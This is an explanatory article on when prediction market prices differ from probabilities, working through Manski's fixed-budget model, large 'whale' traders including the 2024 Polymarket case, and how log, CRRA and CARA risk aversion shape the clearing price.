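# When prediction market prices are not probabilities: the effects of limited budgets and risk aversion

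## What a prediction market price is and what it is compared with

A prediction market is an exchange where people trade contracts whose payoff depends on a future event, such as an election result or an inflation figure. The standard contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not. Its price lies between $0 and $1, and most people read it as a probability. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) opens with the evening of 5 November 2024, when US presidential election contracts traded near 62 cents, and observes that news coverage often converts such a price directly into a percentage. The exchanges encourage this reading. Polymarket titles a section of its documentation "Prices Are Probabilities", and Kalshi describes its prices as traders' collective estimate of how likely an event is.

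Treating a prediction market price as a probability works well as a rough guide, but it is exactly correct only under particular conditions on how much money traders have, how they feel about risk and what else they own.

### The contract and the order book

Suppose the price is π and a trader believes the event has probability q. A buyer gains 1 − π if the event happens and loses π if it does not, so the trader's expected profit from buying one contract is q(1 − π) − (1 − q)π = q − π. Buying therefore looks profitable to any trader whose belief is above the price.

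Someone who thinks the price is too high can buy the opposite contract, "No", which pays $1 if the event does not happen. One Yes and one No together always pay $1, so buying a No at 40 cents is equivalent to selling a Yes at 60 cents. According to Polymarket's documentation, a new market gets its first price when one user offers 60 cents for Yes, another offers 40 cents for No, and the exchange converts their combined $1 into one contract of each kind.

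A contract on an exchange usually has more than one price. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) reproduces Kalshi's order book, the list of open offers, as of 7 May 2025 for a contract on US consumer prices rising more than 0.3% in April. The cheapest Yes on offer cost 32 cents. Only $33.60 worth was available at that price, and anyone buying more would have paid 33 cents for the rest. The highest bid for Yes was 28 cents, so a No cost 72 cents. The last trade was also at 28 cents, so Kalshi's page showed 28%. Polymarket normally displays the midpoint between the best bid and the best offer, and would have shown 30% for the same book.

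Most of the theory leaves out this gap and uses a single market-clearing price, at which the number of contracts some traders want to buy equals the number others want to sell. (Some markets replace the order book with an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price.) Because clearing depends on quantities, beliefs affect the price only through how many contracts each trader wants, which also depends on the trader's money and appetite for risk. In the theory, nearly every difference between price and probability arises from this dependence on money and risk appetite.

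### Where the probability reading came from

The modern markets began at the University of Iowa in 1988, with a market whose prices forecast vote shares rather than probabilities. *Anatomy of an Experimental Political Stock Market* (Forsythe, Nelson and colleagues, 1992) describes how 192 people invested a total of $4,967 in shares in the presidential candidates. Each share paid $2.50 times the candidate's fraction of the popular vote, so dividing its price by $2.50 gave a forecast of that fraction. The organisers considered an all-or-nothing contract but worried that in a runaway election prices would go to the extremes and traders would lose interest. On the eve of the vote, the prices implied a lead for George Bush of 8.1 percentage points. He won by 7.9 points, while the last polls from six organisations put his lead between 4.2 and 11.6 points.

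Forsythe and colleagues took this as support for the "Hayek hypothesis" that markets can work even when each participant knows very little. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) had argued that a price can bring about the solution that "one single mind" with everybody's information might have reached. For example, when tin becomes scarce, its price rises and users economise without needing to know why. Hayek's argument is about getting a good to where it is most useful, and a further argument is needed to conclude that the price of a bet equals a probability. The Iowa market later added contracts paying $1 if a candidate won, and researchers called their prices market probabilities without giving that argument.

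In their widely read survey *Prediction Markets*, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2004) interpret the price as the market's expectation of the probability "assuming risk neutrality", meaning that traders care only about the expected amount of money. They thought this assumption reasonable because the sums at stake are usually small. In *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, Manski (2004) found the empirical literature "uncomfortably vague" about the logical basis for interpreting prices as probabilities. Manski's model shows that when traders disagree and have limited budgets, the price can differ from their average belief even if they are risk-neutral.

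Researchers still read prices as probabilities. In *The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs*, Angelini (2026) subtracts the prices of neighbouring Kalshi inflation contracts to recover a probability distribution. If "above 0.2%" cost 70 cents and "above 0.3%" cost 40 cents, the method would give a 30% chance that inflation is above 0.2% but not above 0.3%. Angelini lists risk preferences and differing beliefs among the "usual caveats".

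### Three different tests

"The price is the probability" can mean at least three things, and a market may satisfy one without the others.

- **Mean belief.** The price equals the average of traders' beliefs, each trader counted once.
- **Best probability.** The price equals the probability that someone holding all the available information would give. Wolfers and Zitzewitz define an efficient prediction market in nearly these terms: no combination of polls or other information can improve on its forecast.
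- **Frequency.** Of all the contracts that trade at 70 cents, 70% pay out, and likewise at every other price. Statisticians call this calibration.

*Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (Satopää, 2017) gives an example in which the average forecast differs from the probability based on all the forecasters' information. Two doctors examine a patient. One sees only a scan and the other only a blood test. Both results are clear, and each doctor gives a probability of 0.9 that the patient is healthy. The average is 0.9, but anyone who saw both results would be more confident.

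Suppose that half of all patients are healthy and that each test is right 90% of the time, with independent errors. Both tests come out clear for 81% of healthy patients and 1% of ill ones, so after two clear results the probability that the patient is healthy is 0.81/0.82, or about 0.988. Now consider a contract that pays $1 if the patient is healthy, and three ways its price might form.

| Price equals | Both tests clear | Tests disagree | Mean belief? | Best probability? | Frequency? |
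|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the two doctors' beliefs | 0.90 | 0.50 | Yes | No | No: 98.8% are healthy at a price of 0.90 |
| First doctor's belief alone | 0.90 | 0.90 or 0.10 | No | No | Yes |
| Probability from the pooled evidence | 0.988 | 0.50 | No | Yes | Yes |

A price that passes the best-probability test will also pass the frequency test, given enough events. But a price can pass the frequency test without being the best probability available. For example, if a market on tomorrow's rain always traded at the local average frequency of rain, its prices would be perfectly calibrated but almost useless for predicting whether it will rain on a particular day.

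The top row of the table is an example of a more general result. Satopää proves that a fixed-weight average of calibrated forecasts based on different information is under-confident, and *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of fifty years of research, also warns that averaging well-calibrated forecasts may give a poorly calibrated one. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, are more optimistic about averages. They point out that if each belief is the true likelihood plus normally distributed noise, the mean belief is an efficient estimate of that likelihood. The disagreement is about why beliefs differ. Averaging cancels random errors, but it loses some of the evidence when each trader holds a different piece. Real traders' beliefs presumably differ for both reasons.

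In the 1988 Iowa market, traders' political preferences influenced their trading, yet the price was accurate. Forsythe and colleagues credited a small group of "marginal traders", who were relatively free of bias and kept trading close to the going price. If they were right, the price would have been more accurate than the participants' average opinion. The evidence is thin, though. Forsythe et al. (1999) conceded that they had no direct test of the explanation, and the biases of Bush and Dukakis supporters could partly have cancelled out in the average anyway.

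*When Do Markets Fully Process Public Information?* (2026) finds that Kalshi prices during games move in the right direction after public news, such as a scoring run, but not far enough, so they fail the best-probability test. Calibration can also change over a contract's life. In *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, Moshrefi (2026) analyzed 23 million trades on sports results and found that prices were close to outcome frequencies in the middle of a contract's life but far from them near its end.

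Theorists have mostly compared the price with traders' mean belief, because they can calculate the price from traders' beliefs, budgets and attitudes to risk without knowing how accurate those beliefs are.

### Why the models need disagreement

Suppose two traders start from the same prior (the probabilities they hold before seeing any evidence) and see the same evidence, so they end up with the same q. Both want to buy below q and sell above it. At exactly q neither expects to gain, and anyone even slightly averse to risk stays out. The two therefore have no reason to trade with each other. An older Kalshi help page, *How are prices calculated?*, nevertheless uses two people who both believe in a 60% chance to illustrate pricing, which supposedly gives a Yes at 60 cents and a No at 40.

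Private information does not solve the problem by itself. Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, proved what economists now call the no-trade theorem. It assumes that:

- traders are risk-averse;
- they have already made every exchange that would benefit them all, so nobody still wants insurance;
- they agree on how to interpret evidence;
- it is common knowledge that the proposed trade is feasible and acceptable to everyone (each knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on).

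Under these conditions new private information produces no trade at all, because the other side's willingness to deal is itself bad news.

In their worked example, Ann and Bob consider a trade in which she would buy a contract from him for 50 cents. One of five signals occurs, and neither trader can fully tell which.

| Signal | Chance of the signal | Chance of the event, given the signal | Ann knows it is | Bob knows it is |
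|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 3 or 4 | 4 or 5 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 5 | 4 or 5 |

Suppose signal 3 occurs. Ann knows only that the signal is 3 or 4, and she gives the event a probability of 2/3. Bob knows only that it is 2 or 3, and he gives the event a probability of 1/3. If they are naive, they trade, and both are pleased with the trade.

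Suppose instead that each considers what the other's willingness to trade implies. Bob would never sell on signal 1, so if Ann knows "1 or 2" and Bob is willing, the signal must be 2. The event then has a 25% chance, and Ann should refuse. Ann would never buy on signal 5, so if Bob knows "4 or 5" and Ann is willing, the signal must be 4 and Bob should refuse. Ann now buys only on "3 or 4" and Bob sells only on "2 or 3", so they can both agree only on signal 3. The event then has a 50% chance, so neither expects to profit at a price of 50 cents, and both decline if they are even slightly risk averse.

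Forsythe and colleagues considered why people traded in the Iowa market, where one trader's gain was always another's loss. They suggested that participants traded for the novelty, for the risk, or because they trusted their own information, judgment or trading skill above other people's. Models of prediction markets are generally based on the last of these reasons. Traders in these models hold different beliefs and keep them after seeing the price, even though every trade requires someone who thinks the opposite. Some such assumption is needed for the models to produce any trades.

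### Utility and attitudes to risk

The number of contracts a trader wants depends on q − π and on how the trader weighs gains against losses. Economists represent this weighing with a utility function u(w), which assigns a number to each level of final wealth w, and assume that the trader buys the number of contracts that gives the highest expected utility. If u is a straight line, the trader is risk-neutral. If u flattens as wealth grows, losing a dollar changes utility more than gaining one does. The trader is then risk-averse and would swap a gamble for a sure sum smaller than its average payout.

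Almost all of this literature uses two families of utility function. Constant relative risk aversion (CRRA) has u(w) = w^(1−γ)/(1−γ), where a higher γ means more caution and γ = 0 is risk neutrality. At γ = 1 the formula is undefined, and log utility, u(w) = ln w, replaces it. Betting to maximise expected log utility, which gamblers call Kelly betting, maximises the long-run growth rate of wealth. Constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) has u(w) = −e^(−aw), where a higher a means more caution.

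An even chance of ending up with $50 or $150 has an expected value of $100. A log-utility trader's expected utility is ½ ln 50 + ½ ln 150 = ln 86.60, so a sure $86.60 would be just as good. The table gives this sure sum for each type of trader, first for these outcomes, then with $1,000 added to both, and then with both original outcomes multiplied by ten.

| Utility | $50 or $150 | $1,050 or $1,150 | $500 or $1,500 |
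|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral (γ = 0) | $100.00 | $1,100.00 | $1,000.00 |
| CRRA, γ = 0.5 | $93.30 | $1,099.43 | $933.01 |
| Log (γ = 1) | $86.60 | $1,098.86 | $866.03 |
| CRRA, γ = 2 | $75.00 | $1,097.73 | $750.00 |
| CARA, a = 0.01 per dollar | $87.99 | $1,087.99 | $569.31 |

The log and CARA traders give up similar amounts to avoid the original gamble, $13.40 and $12.01. If each has another $1,000, the log trader gives up only $1.14 to avoid the same $50 swing, while the CARA trader still gives up $12.01. If wealth and the swing are instead both ten times their original size, the log trader still gives up 13.4% of wealth, but the CARA trader gives up 43%. In a market, this means that a CRRA trader facing a given price stakes the same fraction of wealth whether rich or poor, while a CARA trader stakes the same number of dollars.

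The argument that small stakes make traders nearly risk-neutral holds only when the size of the bet is fixed. In the middle column, with $1,000 in reserve, even the γ = 2 trader gives up little more than $2. But traders choose how much to bet, and one who barely minds a $50 swing will want a much larger position whenever q and π differ. A fully risk-neutral trader will keep buying until the money runs out.

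## Risk-neutral traders with fixed budgets

Manski's model is the simplest in which the price and the traders' mean belief can differ. Its traders are risk-neutral, disagree about the event and each have a fixed budget to bet. They are price takers, meaning that each ignores the effect of their own trade on the price. Budgets are unrelated to beliefs, so optimists and pessimists have the same average budget.

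### From bets to a price

A risk-neutral trader keeps buying as long as q is above π, so anyone whose belief is above the price spends their whole budget on Yes, and anyone whose belief is below it spends their whole budget on No. The size of the disagreement doesn't affect the size of the bet. At a price of 75 cents, someone who puts the probability at 0.76 bets as much as someone with the same budget who is certain.

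A dollar buys 1/π Yes contracts or 1/(1 − π) No contracts. Contracts come in Yes–No pairs, so the market clears only when traders want equal numbers of each. If a share s of all the money goes on Yes, clearing requires

s/π = (1 − s)/(1 − π),

which is true only when s = π. In other words, the price equals the share of the money that traders bet on Yes. Because budgets are unrelated to beliefs, this is also the share of traders whose belief is above the price:

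π = P(q > π).

Only one price satisfies this equation, since the right-hand side falls from 1 to 0 as π rises from 0 to 1. This price is a percentile of traders' beliefs, but which percentile depends on the price. At 75 cents, a quarter of traders have beliefs below the price, so the price is the 25th percentile. At 33 cents, it is the 67th.

Suppose 1,000 traders have $100 each, and their beliefs range evenly from 0.6 to 1, with a mean of 0.80. At a price of 80 cents, 500 traders would bet on each side. The Yes side's $50,000 would buy 62,500 contracts, while the No side's $50,000 would buy 250,000 contracts at 20 cents each. Demand for No would exceed demand for Yes, so the price of Yes must fall. The share of traders with beliefs above a price π is (1 − π)/0.4. The two sides buy equal numbers of contracts when this share equals π, which gives π = 1/1.4, or 0.714. At that price, about 714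 traders buy Yes and 286 buy No, and each group buys 100,000 contracts.

### Why the price leans towards one half

In the example, the sceptics pull the price down because their side is cheaper. When Yes costs 80 cents, a dollar buys four times as many No contracts as Yes contracts, so believers must bet four dollars to balance each dollar the sceptics bet. For an unlikely event, Yes is the cheaper side, and the few optimists pull the price up.

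The price always lies between one half and the median belief. If the median is 0.8, only half the traders would buy at 80 cents, but clearing at that price requires 80% of them to buy, so the price must be lower. When beliefs are spread evenly over an interval of width w within [0, 1], the price's distance from one half is the mean belief's distance from one half divided by 1 + w.

| Beliefs range evenly over | Mean belief | Price |
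|---|---|---|
| 0.75 to 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.773 |
| 0.70 to 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.750 |
| 0.60 to 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.714 |
| 0.30 to 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.500 |
| 0.00 to 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.167 |

The same effect arises in betting on horse races. Many racetracks pool all the bets and divide the pool among those who backed the winner. If the track takes no cut, the share of the pool bet on a horse works like a price. As Manski acknowledges, Ali had already derived the same equation in 1977 for a two-horse race in which everyone bets the same amount. Ali proposed it as an explanation of the favourite–longshot bias, the pattern in which bettors pay too much for unlikely outcomes and too little for likely ones, judged by how often each occurs. In the last row of the table, for example, beliefs centre on 10% and the contract costs 16.7 cents. If the event really has a 10% chance, people who buy such contracts lose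 money on average. Ali's explanation requires beliefs to be right on average, but it does not require anyone to enjoy long odds or systematically misjudge small probabilities.

### What the price reveals about the mean belief

Someone who sees only the price does not know how traders' beliefs are distributed, so Manski asked which mean beliefs are compatible with a given price. If the price is π, a fraction π of traders must believe the event's probability is above π, and the rest must believe it is below π.

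- The mean is highest when the traders above the price are certain of the event and the others are only just below the price. It then approaches π × 1 + (1 − π) × π = 2π − π².
- The mean is lowest when the traders above the price are only just above it and the others are certain that the event will not happen. It then approaches π × π + (1 − π) × 0 = π².

Mixtures of these two patterns produce every value in between. The price is the midpoint of the range, whose width is 2π(1 − π).

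Manski applied this to a contract on the online exchange Tradesports that paid out if Saddam Hussein was no longer Iraq's leader by June 2003. In early October 2002 the contract cost 75 cents. Under the model's assumptions, 75% of traders thought his removal more than 75% likely, and their mean belief was between 0.5625 and 0.9375. (The working paper prints the upper figure as 0.935.) For the 62-cent presidential contract of November 2024, the range would be 0.38 to 0.86.

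When the price is near 0 or 1, the range of possible mean beliefs is narrow in percentage points, which is why Manski describes such prices as very informative. But the range is still wide in proportional terms. At a price of 5 cents, the mean belief could be anything from 0.25% to 9.75%, and that difference may matter a great deal for a rare disaster.

These bounds also show that the price can be further from one half than the mean belief is. If a quarter of traders are sure that the event will not happen and the rest put its probability at just over 0.75, the price is 0.75 and the mean belief is about 0.56. This requires lopsided beliefs, but real disagreements may well be lopsided.

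The price does not show how much traders disagree. It is 75 cents if everyone's belief is close to 0.75, and also if three quarters of traders are almost certain the event will happen and the rest are almost certain it will not.

It doesn't help either if traders learn from the price by moving their beliefs part of the way towards it. Each belief stays on the same side of the price, so the traders' bets don't change and neither does the price. In the earlier example, suppose every trader moves halfway to the price of 0.714. Beliefs now range from 0.657 to 0.857, with a mean of 0.757. The gap between the price and the mean belief has halved because beliefs have moved towards the price, so someone who surveyed the traders afterwards would find the price a better guide to their mean belief than it was to their original one.

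### When budgets and beliefs are related

If optimists have more money than pessimists, the price still equals the share of money bet on Yes, but no longer the share of traders who bet on Yes. Manski's equation and bounds then apply to traders' beliefs weighted by their budgets, rather than with each trader counted equally.

If 90 traders give an event a probability of 0.3, ten give it 0.9, and all have equal budgets, the contract costs 30 cents. The ten optimists have too little money to push the price higher, and the others are indifferent between Yes and No at that price. If the 90 instead have $100 each and the ten have $900 each, both groups hold $9,000 and the price is 50 cents. The price is 20 cents higher, although nobody's belief has changed. It equals neither the mean belief counting each trader once, which is 0.36, nor the wealth-weighted mean, which is 0.60.

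Money in real markets is distributed very unequally among traders. In *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, Crane and Strumpf (2026) analysed trade records for Kalshi's election markets in the month before the 2024 US election. The 0.2% of users with more than 5,000 trades accounted for 79% of the dollar volume. On the main presidential contracts, users who made a single trade put 73% of their money on Kamala Harris, while the most active group put 64% on Donald Trump.

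That looks like a market in which dollars and people disagree, but single-trade users were only 13% of the total. Across all of Kalshi's election markets, about 60% of the money went on the Republican side. Counting each trader equally, the average share was between 55% and 63%. Inequality on this scale can shift a price a long way, but only if the people with the money hold different opinions from everyone else, and on Kalshi the two counts were close. (These figures describe which side people bought, which is only a rough guide to their probabilities.)

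### One very large trader

Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, simulated a market with 100 well-informed bettors and one "whale", a trader with far more money than the others. The whale valued the contract at 0.60, ten percentage points above its expected true value, and never changed its valuation. The whale needed about 40% of all the money before the price showed meaningful error. The paper also derives an approximate formula for the error once the price has settled:

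price error = whale's share of the money × whale's error.

A whale with 40% of the money and a ten-point error therefore moves the price by four points. The 40% threshold applies only when the whale's error is that small. A whale whose valuation is 33 points too high could move the price by the same amount with 12% of the money.

The simulated bettors are risk-averse and bet more when the price is further from their beliefs, whereas Manski's traders bet their whole budget however small the gap. Suppose a whale has 30% of the money and the other traders' beliefs range evenly from 0.4 to 0.6. Without the whale, the price would be 0.50. In Manski's model, the whale raises it to 0.533 whether the whale's belief is 0.60 or 0.95, because the whale spends the whole budget on Yes in both cases. The formula of Smart and colleagues gives a price of 0.53 for a belief of 0.60 and 0.635 for a belief of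 0.95.

In Manski's model, the whale moves the price less when more of the other traders change sides. As the price rises from 0.50 to 0.533, the share of the others who buy Yes falls from half to a third. If their beliefs ranged from 0.2 to 0.8, fewer of them would switch, and the price would reach 0.569. A large trader therefore has the most influence on questions where opinions differ widely. The assumption that traders take the price as given is less realistic here, because a real whale would notice the price moving and might hold some money back.

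Smart and colleagues call these distortions temporary and find that they last longer when other bettors copy the market price or learn slowly. But their formula has no term for time, so the error lasts as long as the whale keeps the same opinion and share of the money.

*How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) reports an experiment on 817 markets on the platform Manifold, which gives evidence that uninformed bets can have lasting effects. Rasooly and Rozzi randomly chose whether to raise each price by five percentage points, lower it by five or leave it alone. Other traders partly reversed the changes, mostly in the first week, but the effects were still visible after 60 days. Markets with more traders were harder to move. Traders could donate winnings in Manifold's main currency to charity but could not redeem them for cash. A follow-up with a currency redeemable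 for dollars gave broadly similar results.

### The Polymarket trader of 2024

The best-known whale, a French trader, bet on Trump in the autumn of 2024. Lake (2024), in *Polymarket says one French whale is responsible for the lion’s share*, put the bets at $28 million. Semafor's *French trader behind bets that shifted US election prediction market* put them at $45 million and reported that Trump's price had risen from 50% in early October to 61%.

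The trader's known bets were on Polymarket, so other exchanges offer a comparison. Crane and Strumpf found that Polymarket's Trump price averaged 59.5% over the last month of the campaign, 2.4 points above Kalshi's and one to two points above prices on the Betfair exchange and at British bookmakers. They did not try to estimate how much of the gap the trader caused. Under the formula of Smart and colleagues, a trader who was 90% sure of a Trump win could have produced the entire 2.4-point gap with about 7% of the money, if the other traders' beliefs averaged 57%.

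The whale's true effect could have been larger than the gap, because traders elsewhere may have treated Polymarket's price as news, which would have pushed prices at Kalshi and the bookmakers in the same direction. *Price Discovery Across Political Prediction Markets* (Aktuğ and Torul, 2026) reports that Polymarket and Betfair together accounted for nearly 85% of "information shares", a measure of how much each exchange contributes to the price movements they have in common.

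Tsang and Yang (2026), in *The Anatomy of Polymarket*, give reasons to expect a smaller effect. They used the public blockchain record of trades to estimate how far a given amount of net buying moved the price, and found that by October it moved the price about a fiftieth as far as in the market's early months. In a revised abstract, they add that money flowed into both sides during the October episode, which they consider more consistent with differing beliefs than with one-sided manipulation. But in Manski's model, money also flows into both sides when a whale moves the price, because the higher price turns some buyers into sellers. The two-sided flow is evidence that other traders resisted the whale, but it does not show that the price stayed where it would have been without the whale.

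The trader may also have had useful information. The Block, a cryptocurrency news site, reported that the trader had seen polls asking people how their neighbours would vote, noticed that Trump did better in them, and commissioned another to check. If that poll was informative, the trader's large budget improved the price. Trump won, and Lake (2024), in *A mystery Polymarket trader bet major money that Trump would win*, reported a payoff of $40 million, but one election is not enough evidence to tell whether this was insight or luck.

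### Does the mean belief matter?

The economist Alex Tabarrok accepted in Marginal Revolution's *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* that the price is not the mean belief, but questioned whether anyone had said it was. He argued that prediction markets are claimed only to have prices that predict events well, perhaps better than anything else. He called Manski's paper "something of a red herring" because it neither challenged this claim nor showed that another way of combining people's information predicts better.

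Manski's theorem is about traders' beliefs, not the accuracy of prices, so it matters to those who read prices as beliefs, as Angelini does with inflation contracts. Its bounds are very wide for differences between prices. In the earlier example of contracts at 70 and 40 cents, subtracting the prices gave 30%. If Manski's model holds for each contract, with a separate budget for each, traders' mean belief that inflation will fall between the two thresholds could be anywhere from 9% to 75%.

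In this model, if beliefs centre on the true probability, prices are biased towards one half. Anyone who knew roughly how widely beliefs were spread could improve the forecast by moving it away from one half, for example from a price of 16.7 cents to a forecast of 10%. Tabarrok's defence therefore depends on how well prices predict outcomes.

The 2024 election provides limited evidence on this. Crane and Strumpf compared forecasts by their Brier scores, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), so lower is better. In the national race, Polymarket, Kalshi, Betfair and the bookmakers scored between 0.166 and 0.185, and three forecasting models based on polls scored between 0.241 and 0.252. But the markets averaged 57% to 60% for Trump and the models 50% to 51%, so the markets would score better if he won. If he had lost, a steady 60% forecast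 would have scored 0.36 and a steady 50% forecast 0.25.

The 56 state and district presidential contests are a somewhat better test, though their results tend to move together. The two exchanges scored 0.040 and 0.041 on these contests, while the two models that covered them scored 0.046 and 0.053 (lower is better). In 24 thinly traded House races, the FiveThirtyEight model scored 0.192 and Kalshi scored 0.241.

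In *Prediction Markets?*, Clinton and Huang examined more than 2,500 political markets from the last five weeks of the campaign and found that identical contracts traded at different prices on different exchanges. At most one of the prices for a given contract can have been the best available prediction. Tabarrok's claim holds roughly for large markets, but "perhaps the best" is too strong as a general rule.

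### Is this the worst case?

Wolfers and Zitzewitz replied differently, by comparing traders with different utility functions. Of those they compared, only risk-neutral traders bet everything whenever their belief differs from the price, however slightly. Risk-averse traders who choose how much to bet stake little when the difference is small, which usually keeps the price close to the mean belief. Wolfers and Zitzewitz wrote that Manski's model "consistently delivers the most extreme results".

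Wolfers and Zitzewitz are right that the gap between the price and traders' mean belief is small when traders roughly agree. Even in Manski's model, beliefs spread evenly from 0.75 to 0.85 produce a gap of only 2.7 points. With the same ten-point spread, they typically found gaps of less than one point for risk-averse traders. The mean belief comes close to Manski's bounds only when some traders are certain and wrong and the others almost agree with the price.

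Whether real people bet everything depends on what counts as their budget. Hardly anyone stakes their life savings on an election, but someone with $50,000 in savings who deposits $100 for entertainment and spends all of it on one candidate behaves like a trader in Manski's model. If people deposit more when they feel surer, the objection partly holds, because budgets are then related to beliefs and bet sizes reflect conviction.

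In Kalshi's records, Manski's model seems to fit small bettors better than large ones. Crane and Strumpf classed traders as two-sided if at least 10% of the money they put into the main presidential contracts was on their less favoured side. These traders supplied 17% of the volume among people with two to ten trades, but 92% among those with more than 5,000. Most of the money traded on Kalshi therefore came from people who adjusted their positions as the price moved. Manski's all-or-nothing bettors do this only when the price crosses their belief.

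## Risk-averse traders who choose how much to bet

When traders are risk-averse, the gap between the price and their mean belief depends on how fast their bets grow as they disagree more with the price, and that rate depends on their utility function.

Apart from the attitude to risk, the assumptions are those of Manski's model, and traders own nothing else whose value depends on the event.

### Log utility

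Suppose a trader with wealth w and belief q buys x contracts at price π. The trader ends up with w + x(1 − π) if the event happens and w − xπ if it does not. (A negative x means selling.) A log-utility trader chooses x to maximise

q ln(w + x(1 − π)) + (1 − q) ln(w − xπ).

At the maximum the derivative with respect to x is zero, so

q(1 − π)/(w + x(1 − π)) = (1 − q)π/(w − xπ),

and solving for x gives

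x = w(q − π)/(π(1 − π)).

Demand is zero when the belief equals the price. It is proportional to wealth, and it rises in a straight line with the belief.

The market clears when the x's of all traders add up to zero. Everyone faces the same π(1 − π), so it cancels out, leaving

Σ wᵢ(qᵢ − π) = 0, or π = Σ wᵢqᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

The price is the wealth-weighted mean belief. If wealth is unrelated to belief, it is also the mean belief with each trader counted once.

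Suppose two traders have $100 each. The optimist gives the event a probability of 0.9 and the sceptic gives it 0.5, so their mean belief is 0.7. At 70 cents, the optimist wants to buy 100 × 0.2/0.21 = 95.2 contracts and the sceptic wants to sell the same number, so the price is 70 cents.

In Manski's model, the price equals the share of all money that goes on Yes. The same is true with log-utility traders, except that each trader in effect divides their money in proportion to belief instead of putting it all on one side. A log-utility trader who gives Yes a probability of q ends up in the same position as someone who spends a fraction q of their wealth on Yes and the rest on No. At 70 cents, the optimist could put $90 on Yes and $10 on No, getting 128.6 Yes contracts and 33.3 No contracts. The 33.3 pairs of Yes and No contracts are worth $33.33 whatever happens, which leaves 95.2 Yes contracts,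 as before.

In the earlier example of 90 traders who believe 0.3 and ten who believe 0.9, log utility gives a price of 36 cents if all are equally rich, and 60 cents if each of the ten optimists has nine times as much money as each of the other traders. *Prediction Market Bias under Risk Aversion and Heterogeneous Beliefs* (He and Treich, 2017) shows that, under log utility, the difference between the price and the plain mean is the covariance between belief and wealth divided by average wealth. The price therefore equals the plain mean only if rich and poor traders hold the same beliefs on average.

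Many gamblers find full Kelly betting too volatile and stake a fixed fraction λ of the Kelly amount. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, show that such a trader bets like a full Kelly bettor with λ times the wealth. The price is then an average of beliefs weighted by λ times each trader's wealth. If the optimist bets half the Kelly amount and the sceptic bets all of it, the price falls from 0.70 to (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5)/1.5 = 0.633. They also show that betting a fraction λ is the same as betting full Kelly with a belief of λq + (1 − λ)π, where q is the trader's own belief and π is the market price, so half-Kelly suits someone who gives the two equal weight.

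Researchers often assume demand of this straight-line form without deriving it from a utility function. In their study of the 2024 election markets, Crane and Strumpf assume that each trader's demand is some positive number times q − π. They describe the resulting weighted average as "a benchmark rather than a universal equilibrium relationship".

### More and less cautious traders

With constant relative risk aversion γ, the same maximisation gives

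x = w(R − 1)/(1 + π(R − 1)), where R = [q(1 − π)/((1 − q)π)]^(1/γ).

The expression in square brackets is the trader's odds on the event, q/(1 − q), divided by the market's odds, π/(1 − π). R is the trader's wealth if the event happens divided by their wealth if it does not, given the bet they choose. At γ = 1, the formula reduces to the one for log utility. At a higher γ, R is closer to 1 and the trader bets less.

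With constant absolute risk aversion a, demand does not depend on wealth:

x = (1/a)[ln(q/(1 − q)) − ln(π/(1 − π))].

The number of contracts a trader buys is proportional to the gap between the trader's log-odds and the market's. If all traders have the same risk aversion a, the market clears when the log-odds of the price equal the average of the traders' log-odds. In the example, the optimist's odds are 9 to 1 and the sceptic's are 1 to 1. Averaging their logarithms gives odds of 3 to 1, or a price of 75 cents.

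The table shows how many contracts the two traders want at 70 cents, their mean belief, and the price at which the market clears.

| Traders' utility | Optimist would buy at 70 cents | Sceptic would sell at 70 cents | Clearing price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral, fixed budget of $100 | 142.9 | 333.3 | 0.50 |
| CRRA, γ = ½ | 129.5 | 190.5 | 0.659 |
| Log (γ = 1) | 95.2 | 95.2 | 0.70 |
| CRRA, γ = 2 | 57.6 | 45.5 | 0.724 |
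| CARA, a = 0.01 per dollar | 135.0 | 84.7 | 0.75 |

One trader's belief is 20 points above the 70-cent price and the other's is 20 points below. At that price, the amount one wants to buy equals the amount the other wants to sell only if they have log utility. If they are less cautious than that, the seller wants to trade more than the buyer, so the price has to fall. It has to rise if they are more cautious, because the buyer then wants to trade more.

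Budgets limit how much less cautious traders can bet. At γ = ½ and a price of 70 cents, the optimist would stake $91 of the $100 and could buy little more, however confident. The sceptic would sell 190 contracts but risk only $57, because each No contract costs 30 cents. As γ falls towards zero, both traders stake their whole budgets and the price approaches Manski's 50 cents.

More cautious traders stay well within their budgets, and the size of their bets depends on how far their odds are from the market's. The optimist's odds of 9 to 1 are 3.9 times the market's 7 to 3, but the market's odds are only 2.3 times the sceptic's. So the optimist bets more, although both beliefs are the same number of percentage points from the price. The same difference in percentage points is a larger ratio of odds when the probabilities are close to 0 or 1, so traders with extreme beliefs have more influence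 on the price. At γ = 1, this effect and the effect of limited budgets cancel exactly.

As γ rises, the CRRA price approaches the CARA price, and is already 0.739 at γ = 5. But the two differ sharply if a trader is sure the event will happen, because a CARA trader then wants an unlimited number of contracts at any price below $1, while a CRRA trader can never stake more than their wealth.

Setting γ = 2 raises the price above 0.70, whereas halving both traders' Kelly bets leaves it unchanged. At γ = 2 and a price of 70 cents, the optimist buys 60% as much as a Kelly bettor would, but the sceptic sells only 48% as much, so the price rises.

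In *Risk Aversion, Beliefs, and Prediction Market Equilibrium*, Gjerstad (2004) proved that this pattern holds when all traders have the same γ, wealth is unrelated to belief, and beliefs are symmetric about their mean.

- If γ is between ½ and 1, the price lies between the mean belief and one half. The same is true of risk-neutral and risk-seeking traders.
- If γ is above 1, the price is further from one half than the mean belief is.

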